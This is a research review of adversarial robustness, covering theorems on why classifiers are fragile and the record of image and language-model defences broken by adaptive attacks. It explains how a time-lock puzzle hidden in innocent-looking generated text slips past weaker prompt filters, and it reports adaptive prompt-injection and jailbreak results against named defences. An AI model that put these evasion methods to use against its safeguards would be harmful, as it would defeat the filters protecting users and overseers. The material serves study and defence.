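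Photographs do not follow a bell curve, so numbers calculated for data that does may not apply to them. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) therefore estimates concentration for each dataset, because concentration limits how robust any model can be.

### An accurate classifier that has to be fragile

A different argument concerns the information a classifier uses. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues invented a task in which the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and each input is a list of numbers. The first number equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the other $d$ numbers follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is tiny.

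With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, each weak number is almost useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01 around $0.03y$, so its sign gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak number by 0.06 can move that centre from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, after which the sign of the average usually gives the wrong label.

No classifier can avoid this. In 5% of ordinary inputs, the first number is misleading and the weak numbers are right. A classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs can get at most a fifth of that 5% wrong, so it must usually rely on the weak numbers when the two conflict. After the attack, 95% of inputs have a correct first number and misleading weak ones. These look exactly like the 5% of ordinary inputs where the weak numbers are right, so the classifier gets at most a fifth of them right, which limits its robust accuracy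 to 19%. For a classifier with 96% accuracy on ordinary inputs, the limit is 76%.

The conclusion depends entirely on the data. If the first number were always right, a classifier could use it alone and be perfect with or without an attacker. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a task for which no classifier is both highly accurate and robust. Even in that task, robustness requires giving up little accuracy, since a classifier that uses only the first number is 95% accurate with or without an attacker. Robust image classifiers also lose some accuracy on clean images, but that could be because photographs have this structure or because training is still imperfect.

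### A minimum size for smooth networks

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, found a limit that depends on the size of the network. They measured fragility by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that the output can change per unit of distance moved by the input. Suppose a network with $p$ parameters fits $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, and fits them more closely than the noise in their labels justifies. Apart from a factor for how closely it fits, its sensitivity must then be at least of the order of

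$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

To see why, suppose the labels are coin flips and we pick one function before looking at any data. If the inputs are concentrated in the way the geometric theorems require, a smooth function gives nearly the same output on almost all of them, so it is very unlikely to match a random mix of labels. The chance that it matches all $n$ is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family of networks with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about $e^{\,p-nd/L^2}$. This is tiny unless $L$ reaches about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

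The standard collection of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so $nd$ is about 47 million. A network with 200,000 parameters would need a sensitivity of about 15, one with 3 million about 4, and one with 47 million about 1. If the whole dataset is about one unit across, a sensitivity of 15 lets the output change from $-1$ to $+1$ over a distance of 0.13.

Digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke assumed between 15 and 150, which implies that a robust classifier needs roughly one to ten million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on digits jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison "highly speculative". By the same reasoning, a robust ImageNet classifier would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, but the robustly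 trained networks of the time had at most about a billion.

The law assumes noisy labels, concentrated inputs and weights that are not extremely large. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends it to inputs that are not concentrated, but the assumption of noise is harder to remove. Without noise, a small network might fit the data smoothly, and it is unclear how much noise the labels of photographs contain. The law also does not apply if training stops before the network fits the noise.

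The constants are weak too. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) derives them, including a factor of at most 1/512 in front of the square root. That factor alone would reduce the 15 in the example to 0.03. The law is therefore better evidence of how sensitivity changes with size than of how sensitive any particular network must be. It also allows a smooth fit given enough parameters, and Bubeck and Sellke show how to build a smooth function that fits the data with about $nd$ of them.

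### Robust classifiers that training cannot find

A robust classifier might exist but take too long to find. In *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019) listed four possible reasons why known methods fail: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet found the right algorithm. They argued against the data explanation by proving that, under standard assumptions, a fairly small number of examples is enough to identify a robust classifier whenever one exists, although the search might take exponential time.

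Bubeck and colleagues then built tasks where it does. In one, the learner has to distinguish random strings of bits from strings that a cryptographic generator produced using two secret prime numbers. Anyone who knows the primes can tell the strings apart, even after an attacker has altered many of the bits. A learner that sees only labelled examples can do little better than guess. They then added one more number to each string, which differs slightly between the classes and so reveals the label. With ordinary training, the learner immediately finds this number and classifies every string correctly. But an attacker can erase the number with a tiny change, after which the learner can again do little better than guess.

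Akshay Degwekar and Vinod Vaikuntanathan pointed out that in the first version, an attacker could also corrupt the generator's starting value, which might defeat even someone who knew the primes. They fixed the construction with an error-correcting code.

The proof for a second task needs no cryptography, but it covers only algorithms that learn from averages over the data. These algorithms include the gradient descent used to train neural networks.

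Both tasks are artificial. Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question is whether anything similar holds for natural data, and there is no agreed mathematical description of natural images to start from.

### Why a weaker filter must miss some prompts

Similar reasoning applies to the classifiers that guard language models. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) studied prompt filters that have much less computing time than the model they protect. They proved that, for some models, an attacker can write harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from innocent ones.

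The attacker hides the request in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. He multiplies two large primes to get $N$, picks a number $r$, and uses

$$r^{\,2^t} \bmod N$$

as the key to encrypt the request. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square $r$ a total of $t$ times in sequence, and extra processors do not help. The attacker knows the primes $p$ and $q$, so he can first replace the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$. With primes 5 and 7 and $t=10$, the exponent falls from 1,024 to 16, and four squarings replace ten. With large primes and a very large $t$, the saving is enormous.

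The encrypted request looks like random bits, which would be suspicious in a prompt. To disguise it, the attacker uses a language model, which normally draws on random bits to choose among likely next words. The attacker supplies the encrypted bits instead, and this model produces an ordinary-looking message on an innocent subject. The guarded model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that lacks the time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish the message from an innocent one.

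The proof requires a guarded model that will go through all these steps, so Ball and colleagues built one. They concede that its behaviour is contrived, but reply that attacks on cryptographic systems have often looked contrived before someone used them. The theorem shows that no filtering method works for every model, but not that a given developer's model has the weakness.

It also applies only to filters without access to the model's internals. Anthropic's latest classifiers begin with a probe that reads the model's activations, which might reveal a harmful request once the model has decrypted it.

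Another safeguard is to filter the model's replies. Ball and colleagues prove that these output filters can fail too, but only where harm is hard to recognise in the reply itself. That might include a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers, but not readable instructions for making a weapon.

### The assumptions after autumn 2026

The theorems about geometry, accuracy and network size make assumptions about data but do not depend on unproved conjectures about computation. The computational results do, so they are more vulnerable to the series of breakthroughs that AI systems produced in complexity theory and cryptography in October and November 2026.

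| Result | Assumption about computation | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from averages cannot find the robust classifier | None | Unaffected |
| No efficient learner can find it | Quadratic residuosity, which fails if factoring is easy | No public break |
| A filter weaker than the model misses prompts | Time-lock puzzles, built from RSA numbers or lattices | No public break without a quantum computer |
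| Every efficient filter misses prompts if the model shares a secret key with the attacker | One-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse | Stands |
| The same, if the model publishes a key | Public-key encryption | Stands |

The most famous assumption to be refuted was the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, but none of these theorems uses it. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm takes about $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps for $n$ variables. This is far slower than the polynomial time that would threaten cryptography in general. At a million variables, the factor $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, which shrinks the exponent, is still about 0.97, ignoring constants.

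One-way functions could not exist if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. Whether P equals NP remains an open question, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October brought it no closer to an answer. A month later, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he recalled arguing in 2022 that the world was heading towards all the benefits of P = NP "without losing cryptography".

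Factoring has become somewhat easier in theory. Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$*, used the method behind the 3-SAT result to factor without randomness in fewer steps than the previous limit of about $N^{1/5}$. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, reports that Google's Cogentic system then proved a faster bound. Neither algorithm runs in polynomial time. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure in practice. These theorems allow numbers of any length, so an attack that only forces people to use longer keys does not affect them.

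Lattices were meant to provide puzzles that even a quantum computer could not shortcut. Anthropic's November result weakens that hope for lattices with extra algebraic structure. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) explains that a quantum computer could solve the structured problems Ring-LWE and Module-LWE in quasi-polynomial time, which is only a little slower than polynomial. He adds that the constants make the algorithm impractical. This attack would not work on a time-lock puzzle built on unstructured lattices.

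There is also an unpublished discovery. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed on December 3 that the discovery affects algorithms in current use but would not name them. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that it concerns factoring. But American guidance issued the day before still suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), which would be odd advice if RSA had been broken.

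An efficient way to factor large numbers would help the defender here, because a filter could use it to open the puzzles. But one form of the impossibility would hold despite any advance in mathematics. If the model and the attacker share a secret random string as long as the request, the attacker can combine the string with the request to make a prompt that is perfectly random to everyone else. No filter could detect that prompt, however much computing power it had. This form requires a much stronger assumption, that the model is collaborating with the attacker.

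### Human vision as a counterexample

Bubeck and colleagues argue against the claim that no robust classifier exists by pointing out that people recognise photographs despite changes that defeat the best classifiers. One geometric argument for the claim rests on the assumption that a smooth function turns Gaussian noise into images. Under that assumption, every classifier must be vulnerable to small changes, including human vision. Since human vision doesn't seem to be vulnerable, the function is probably not smooth enough for the conclusion to matter.

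The evidence from human vision has limits. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people make many mistakes on image benchmarks, and that networks may beat them by using fragile patterns that people ignore. Researchers also cannot compute gradients through a human brain, so they have never attacked human vision as directly as they attack networks. Even so, people make errors on some altered images. Human vision shows that a robust classifier exists, but it doesn't show that training can find one with little computation, because evolution may have used far more.

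Human vision is imperfect, but it is much more robust than current networks at the limits used in the standard tests, and none of these theorems shows that a network could not match it. The theorems therefore give people who rely on attack and repair no reason to stop at today's 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, although the law of Bubeck and Sellke suggests that further gains may require larger networks. Researchers who want an explanation can use the theorems to decide what to measure, such as how concentrated a dataset is or how many of its useful patterns are fragile.

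The result on filters gives those who prefer guarantees a reason to favour designs that do not have to recognise an attack. CaMeL is one such design, because its fixed plan holds even if a hidden instruction is impossible to detect. CaMeL does not address jailbreaks, and defenders against those can still only try to make undetected prompts rare and hard to find.

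## Do defences that stop known attacks stop new ones?

No theorem rules out making networks robust by fixing one failure at a time, so the best test of that approach is how well past fixes have kept working against new attacks. Since 2017, researchers have tested published defences in batches, tailoring their attacks to each one, and most of the defences have failed. The main exception among image classifiers is adversarial training, and the reason it survived matters to the dispute over whether robustness requires a theory.

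### Three rounds of re-testing

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods from seven papers for spotting altered images. One method was to add an eleventh label, "adversarial", to a digit classifier and train it on altered digits. It caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker did not know about it, but an attacker who knew succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected network.

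Several of the detectors looked for traits that altered images supposedly share, such as unusual statistics. Carlini and Wagner produced altered images without those traits. The traits came from the particular attacks people were using, and adversarial examples need not have them.

The next year, Carlini and Wagner wrote *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* with Anish Athalye. They examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading conference, had just accepted. All nine were said to resist an attacker who knows everything about the network, but none came with a proof. The three researchers' attacks broke six completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training. One was the version by Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

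Developers responded by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. Hardly any did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then got past all thirteen defences they picked from leading conferences.

| Re-test | Defences tested | Defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | 10 |
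| *Obfuscated Gradients*, 2018 | 9 | 6 fully, 1 partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | 13 |

The 2020 result is the most troubling, because most of those developers had tried to break their own defences and failed. Many had reused an attack that somebody else had adapted to an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, only simpler attacks aimed at the part each defence depended on. They chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so we can't infer what share of all defences would fail. They also said that some of the underlying ideas might still help a little.

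### How a defence can hide its weakness

Seven of the nine defences in the 2018 test had obfuscated gradients, which made the attacker's search for harmful changes fail even though such changes still existed.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the network sees the image. Pixels at 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so the slope of the loss with respect to such a pixel is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But the network itself is no more robust than before. An attacker with the usual limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, can raise a pixel from 0.52 to 0.551, which rounds to 0.6. The network then receives a change about three times as large as the limit. The attacker can find which pixels to raise by ignoring the rounding while computing slopes, then putting it back to check the result.

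Rounding produces what *Obfuscated Gradients* calls a shattered gradient. Other defences add randomness, which changes the slope each time the network runs, so an attacker has to average over many runs. Others put the image through such a long chain of calculations that the slope shrinks to nothing or grows without limit, so an attacker has to replace the chain with something simpler.

If tests of a defence break any of the following patterns, the attack's search for harmful changes is probably at fault. An attack that takes many steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single step, and an attack that uses gradients should beat one that doesn't. Random guessing shouldn't find harmful changes that projected gradient descent (PGD) missed. Allowing larger changes should make attacks succeed more often, and with no limit on the change, every attack should succeed.

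Researchers soon began to treat passing these five checks as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the checks do not cover every case, so passing them does not prove that a defence is sound.

A defence called k-Winners-Take-All shows how far the measured accuracy can fall. Its developers spoiled the gradient on purpose. In each layer, the network keeps the $k$ largest outputs and sets the rest to zero:

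$$\phi_k(z)_j = \begin{cases} z_j & \text{if } z_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If a layer's outputs are 3.0 and 2.9 and $k$ is 1, the next layer receives 3.0 and 0. A tiny change to the image might raise the second output to 3.1, and the next layer would then receive 0 and 3.1. The network's scores jump so much that the slope at any one point is useless to an attacker.

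The developers combined this with adversarial training and reported 50.0% robust accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the slope over $M = 20{,}000$ randomly shifted copies of the image,

$$\bar g(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta_j, y),$$

where each $\eta_j$ is random noise. The jumps largely cancelled out, leaving the broader slope of the loss. Following it reduced robust accuracy to 0.16%.

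RobustBench lists another k-Winners-Take-All network, built on a different architecture. Its robust accuracy is 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40%, less than half as much, under a search with more restarts. The 0.16% was measured on a different model, so the three numbers don't form one steady decline, but each is far below the original claim.

Adversarial training alone gives about 44%, so adding k-Winners-Take-All made the network much worse. Adversarial training uses the same gradients as an attacker to find harmful changes to the input. k-Winners-Take-All made those gradients unreliable, so training could no longer find harmful changes and the network learned from harmless ones instead. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same problem in several other combined defences.

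This helps explain why plain adversarial training survived. It leaves the gradients usable, so the trainer can find harmful changes and evaluators can check the result with the same tools. Mądry and colleagues had also run all the checks for obfuscated gradients on their own network before anyone had compiled those checks into a list.

### Twelve defences for language models

By 2025, researchers working on language models were repeating the early mistakes of image research. They tested defences mostly on fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose search programs not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve such defences. Most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

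| Kind of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden check | Data Sentinel, MELON | Above 80% and 95% |

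MELON, one of the hidden checks, runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent tries to use the same tools both times, the instruction to use them probably came from the material it was reading rather than the user. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the search for attacks had no information about this scheme, and 95% when it did.

The second row of the table is the most relevant to the repair view. MetaSecAlign was trained on examples of prompt injection, and standard attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare this with early adversarial training on images, when networks learned to resist a weak or fixed set of changes and failed against others. They think adversarial training has worked only when it searches for new attacks throughout training, and that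 even then it protects only against the kinds of attack it searches for.

They also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded every time. The comparison favours people slightly, because one contestant's success counted as a success for the whole group. Still, it shows that a defence can withstand a strong automated attack and still have weaknesses that people will find.

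Nasr and colleagues did not aim to measure how hard each defence was to break, and they acknowledge that filters stop unsophisticated attackers. The twelve defences they tested did not include Constitutional Classifiers, which aim to make attacks take a lot of effort, or CaMeL, which does not depend on recognising attacks.

### Weak tests and second attempts

Part of the gap between reported and actual robustness comes from the tests. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, built a simple filter that uses a language model to rewrite whatever a tool returns, leaving out anything that looks like an instruction. On the AgentDojo benchmark, no attack got through. They then attacked the filter in three stages on one part of AgentDojo, using the benchmark's ordinary attacks first, then more deceptive ones, and finally a language model that revised its attempts.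 The attacks' total success rate rose to 30%. Against a rival defence, PromptArmor, whose reported rate was 0.47%, it rose to 75.5%.

Benchmarks can also exaggerate the danger. Another popular one, Agent Security Bench, gave agents attacker-controlled tools whether or not they had asked for them, and counted any use of those tools as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let agents choose their own tools, the attack success rate fell from about 70% to 9.25%.

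Even an attacker who learns nothing can try again. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) compared two attacks on two small models. The first made one attempt per request, taken from a fixed list, and the second allowed another language model up to ten attempts. The second attack's success rates were 8 to 40 percentage points higher. On one of the models, the success rate against the best defence rose from 9.7% to 45.0%.

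Repetition could easily account for all of that increase. If each attempt had an independent 9.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 64% of the time ($1-0.903^{10}$). The real figure is lower, probably because the defence protects some requests much better than others. An attacker that never saw the model's replies still succeeded on 41 of 100 sampled requests. For a defence of this kind, the success rate of a single attempt is a poor guide to how often an attacker who keeps trying will succeed.

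*AutoDojo* (2026) repeats the main finding with an attack that needs far fewer resources, in which a language model improves the planted instructions over a small number of tries. Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero, but four of them failed against this one. The exception was Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent may make. In general, defences built into the system around the model held up better than those that relied on the model itself.

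### AI systems that break defences

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because each defence needed an attack designed for it. That held for a few years. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 51 working implementations of published image defences and 24 tidied-up ones from a teaching course. The agents had to read about each defence, study its code and write an attack. One agent broke 75% of the teaching examples but only 13% of the published defences, where the best result was 21%. Giving the models the published paper that explained how to break a defence hardly helped.

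Those models are now badly out of date. In *Claudini* (March 2026), AI agents did research without people and invented attack algorithms that beat more than thirty existing ones. Against an open safety model whose weights they could access, the new algorithms succeeded on up to 80% of dangerous requests that had not been used to develop them, compared with at most 50% for earlier algorithms. *Claudini* proposes that any new defence should at least have to withstand this kind of automated research.

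Automated attackers could help the repair view more than they help its critics. Adversarial training worked for images because trainers could use PGD to generate a strong attack at every step, and nobody had anything comparable for language models. An AI system that invents attacks could supply them. But attackers can use the same systems, and Nasr and colleagues warn developers against designing a defence around any particular automated attack, because a model can learn to resist that attack but few others.

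### Retraining a Go program

Go is a good setting for testing whether vulnerabilities can be repaired, because its rules are clear and a general lack of skill cannot explain KataGo's defeats.

In the attack that Wang and colleagues discovered, KataGo surrounds a small group of its opponent's stones with a ring of its own. It treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save any of it. Amateurs can easily learn to avoid this. KataGo's developers began adding such positions to its training in December 2022. Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two of their own by training new opponents against each.

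| Defence | Against earlier opponents | Against new opponents | Computing power for the attack, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-made ring positions | Never lost to the original attacker | Lost 92% to a variant of the ring attack and 91% to a different trick | 8% and 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Lost a few per cent | Lost 81% to one opponent; lost 42% to another, even with very deep search | Under 5% and 26% |
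| A different type of network | Lost 2.5% to the original attacker | Lost 78%, even with very deep search | – |

The repairs gave KataGo some protection. After nine rounds, the opponent that won 81% of its games did so when KataGo examined 512 positions before each move, which is more than it needs to play at a superhuman level. When KataGo examined 4,096, the same opponent won only 4%, and training that opponent further did not help. Protecting the program from any one opponent also took relatively little computing power. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as retraining the defender. Tseng and colleagues think that a large and varied enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, if researchers can find a faster way to produce them.

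Most of the new attacks, though, were variations on the earlier one, with a ring that was longer, in another part of the board, or around a smaller group of stones. People consider these differences minor, and a player who understands the danger can deal with all of them. The retrained program had learned to handle the rings it had seen without learning what makes a ring vulnerable. This is the best available evidence for the view that people who fix a failure without understanding it have to start again with each new variation.

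A defence based on an explanation of the failure did no better. KataGo's developer had suggested that the fault lay in its convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and so might misjudge a group of stones that extends far across the board. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a strong Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program had the same weakness. They now suspect self-play, because a program that learns only from games against itself may never encounter the positions that would expose its mistake. The experiment still ruled out a plausible cause, which another round of retraining could not have done.

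### A new kind of change

In all the image tests above, the attacker stayed within the limit the developers had chosen, and the Go opponents played only legal moves. These attackers succeeded by searching better among the attacks that the defence was supposed to withstand. An attacker can also use changes the developers never considered, and there is less reason to expect training to help with those.

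To see why, suppose one classifier decides between two labels by reading a single pixel, which is always 0.5 above or below mid-grey. Another adds up 100 different pixels, each 0.1 above or below. To bring the first classifier's score to zero, an attacker must change its pixel by 0.5, which is a change of 0.5 in both the L-infinity and the L2 norm. The attacker can bring the second classifier's score to zero by changing all 100 pixels by 0.1, which is a change of 0.1 in L-infinity but $\sqrt{100\times 0.1^2} = 1$ in L2.

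The first classifier is therefore five times as robust as the second in L-infinity but half as robust in L2. Adversarial training under an L-infinity limit of 0.2 would favour the first, since the second would fail at that limit. An attacker with an L2 limit of 0.7 could then defeat the first classifier but not the second.

Real networks behave similarly. *Obfuscated Gradients* notes, citing earlier experiments, that training only on L-infinity changes gives limited robustness under other measures of distance. The digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues withstood L-infinity attacks but proved fragile in L2. Direct evidence is fairly thin, partly because evaluators have to stay within the limit a developer set in order to refute the developer's claim. The record of broken defences therefore contains few tests of attacks outside that limit.

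Language models have no such limit, so a better search is hard to distinguish from a new kind of attack. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) provide an unusually clear case in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, which studies agents that browse websites for a user and may encounter malicious pop-ups. In an older benchmark, the pop-ups openly stated what the attacker wanted, and several defences reduced the attacks' success rate almost to zero. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues made pop-ups that looked like ordinary notices and hid the malicious destination in the page's code.

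They tested 21 combinations of defence and agent. In 16 of them, the pop-ups succeeded at least 87% of the time before being adapted to any defence, so an unfamiliar style of attack was enough to defeat most of the defences. Adapting the pop-ups raised the average success rate to about 92%, and made a large difference mainly where a defence had been working well. For one type of agent, for example, it raised the success rate against a detector called SnapGuard from 15.9% to 80.6%.

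The researchers then retrained another detector on the new pop-ups. The unadapted attack's success rate fell from about 90% to zero. But the detector also flagged harmless versions of the same pop-ups 38.9% of the time for one type of agent and 76.7% for the other, up from 1.1%. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups of that style in general. An agent that often stops at harmless cookie notices or login pages is not much use, and an attacker could still switch to something other than a pop-up.

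### Defences that began with an explanation

The failures of repair don't show that explanation works better, because several of the broken defences came from an explanation.

Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that networks are fragile because they are too close to linear. Thermometer encoding was designed to break that linearity. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50%, or 80% with adversarial training. The attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients* reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. The 30% is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding because, as with k-Winners-Take-All, the training had relied on a weak attack.

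PixelDefend was based on a different theory, that altered images would hardly ever occur naturally. It used a model of natural images to replace each input with a similar but more probable image. Its reported accuracy of 46% fell to 9%, and it did not make a network that already had adversarial training more robust.

Ensemble Everything Everywhere looked stronger than either. It combines noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, collects predictions from several layers of the network, and merges them by a rule meant to stop any one layer from dominating. Attacks on it often produced recognisable pictures, as attacks on robust networks tend to. Zhang and colleagues reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.8% under AutoAttack to 54.0% with a longer run of PGD, then to 32.6% by computing the gradients without the merging rule, and to 27.5% by averaging over the noise. Further tuning reduced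 it to 11.3%, which shows that attacks on a network can produce recognisable pictures even when the network is not robust.

The attackers made a mistake too. Their first evaluation reported a robust accuracy near zero, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that an error in the code had let the changes exceed the limit by up to 20 times. An attack proves a weakness only if somebody checks that the altered images stay within the limit. The note also argues that the defence's remaining robustness is not trivial, and that many of the changes that fool it would also mislead a person. If that is right, the usual limit of 8/255 may sometimes allow changes that alter what an image shows. Zhang and colleagues found such changes in some of their images but not in others. Even so, 11% is only about a quarter of what adversarial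 training had achieved six years earlier.

On images, then, adversarial training with a strong attack has a better record than both its cruder versions and the early defences built from theories. Mądry and colleagues defined precisely what the attacker could do, searched hard for the worst-case inputs within those limits, and trained the model on them. Researchers still have no such definition for language models, and until recently they had no strong search either. Defences for language models may have failed because these tools were missing, rather than because repair is hopeless.

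The broken defences are weaker evidence against the theories behind them. Thermometer encoding hid the gradient, but its developers never showed that it removed the linearity they blamed for the network's fragility. Linearity could therefore still be the cause, even though the defence failed. To test such a theory, researchers would have to measure the supposed cause before and after adding the defence, and then attack the defended network as hard as they would any other.

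## Does more data and computing power close the gap?

If adversarial training kept improving as networks and datasets grew, engineers could achieve robustness without learning why networks are fragile. Elsewhere in deep learning, larger networks and more data have reduced errors so regularly that researchers can use formulas called scaling laws to forecast the gains from small experiments. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted scaling laws to adversarially trained classifiers and used the results to design the network that still led the RobustBench leaderboard in April 2026.

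### A scaling law for robust classifiers

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so Bartoldson and colleagues used image generators to make up to 100 million more, and varied how realistic the generated pictures were. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters (weights), on datasets of different sizes and qualities. One of their formulas predicts the loss from three numbers:

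$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+F)^{\epsilon}.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. $F$ is the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, which is zero for a perfect match. The other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. The loss is the TRADES loss, which covers both altered and unaltered images.

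A larger network shrinks the term with $N$, and a larger dataset shrinks the term with $D$. Neither changes the last term, so the loss cannot fall below it. Better images reduce this minimum, but even with perfect images it is still $E$. The formula also predicted the losses on two sets of generated images that the researchers had not used to estimate the constants.

The floor was 0.56 with one of the best generators. The formula predicts a loss of 0.61 after $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, thousands of times more than the leading network needed. Perfect images would give a loss of 0.53 for the same computation. At that scale, perfecting the images would lower the loss by 0.08, compared with only 0.05 from unlimited further computation on the existing kind of images.

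The law showed that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. With the same computing budget, a network less than a third of the size scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, about one point more than the record holder. A network trained on 500 million images in a bigger run scored 73.71% and topped the leaderboard.

But the law also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however much computing power goes into training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations even with unlimited perfect data. Running that many operations would take 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024 about 3,000 years.

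I would not put much weight on the exact number, because it is extrapolated from runs of about $10^{21}$ operations to one up to a billion times larger. Another formula that fitted the same experiments gave a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48 for perfect images. The law also describes only one family of networks and one training method. A better method would change the constants, but we can't tell from the law what that method would be, because it describes how the loss falls and not why.

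Nobody seems to have closed the gap yet on small pictures. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, the leader on RobustBench in April 2026 was a network from 2023 with 42.66% robust accuracy. Scale has brought larger gains on ImageNet. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes AdvXL, a project that adversarially trained a network of about a billion parameters on about five billion examples. The network reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71% robust accuracy for changes of up to 4/255, the latter more than ten points above earlier work.

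### When people get the attacked images wrong

A plateau at 90% could mean that the formula is wrong, or that the test contains images nobody could classify correctly. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 altered test images, out of 10,000, that their best network had misclassified. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 then tried to label them.

The people got about 64% right on average, roughly 25 percentage points lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have labelled all the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their overall score would be 90.46%, almost exactly where the scaling law levels off.

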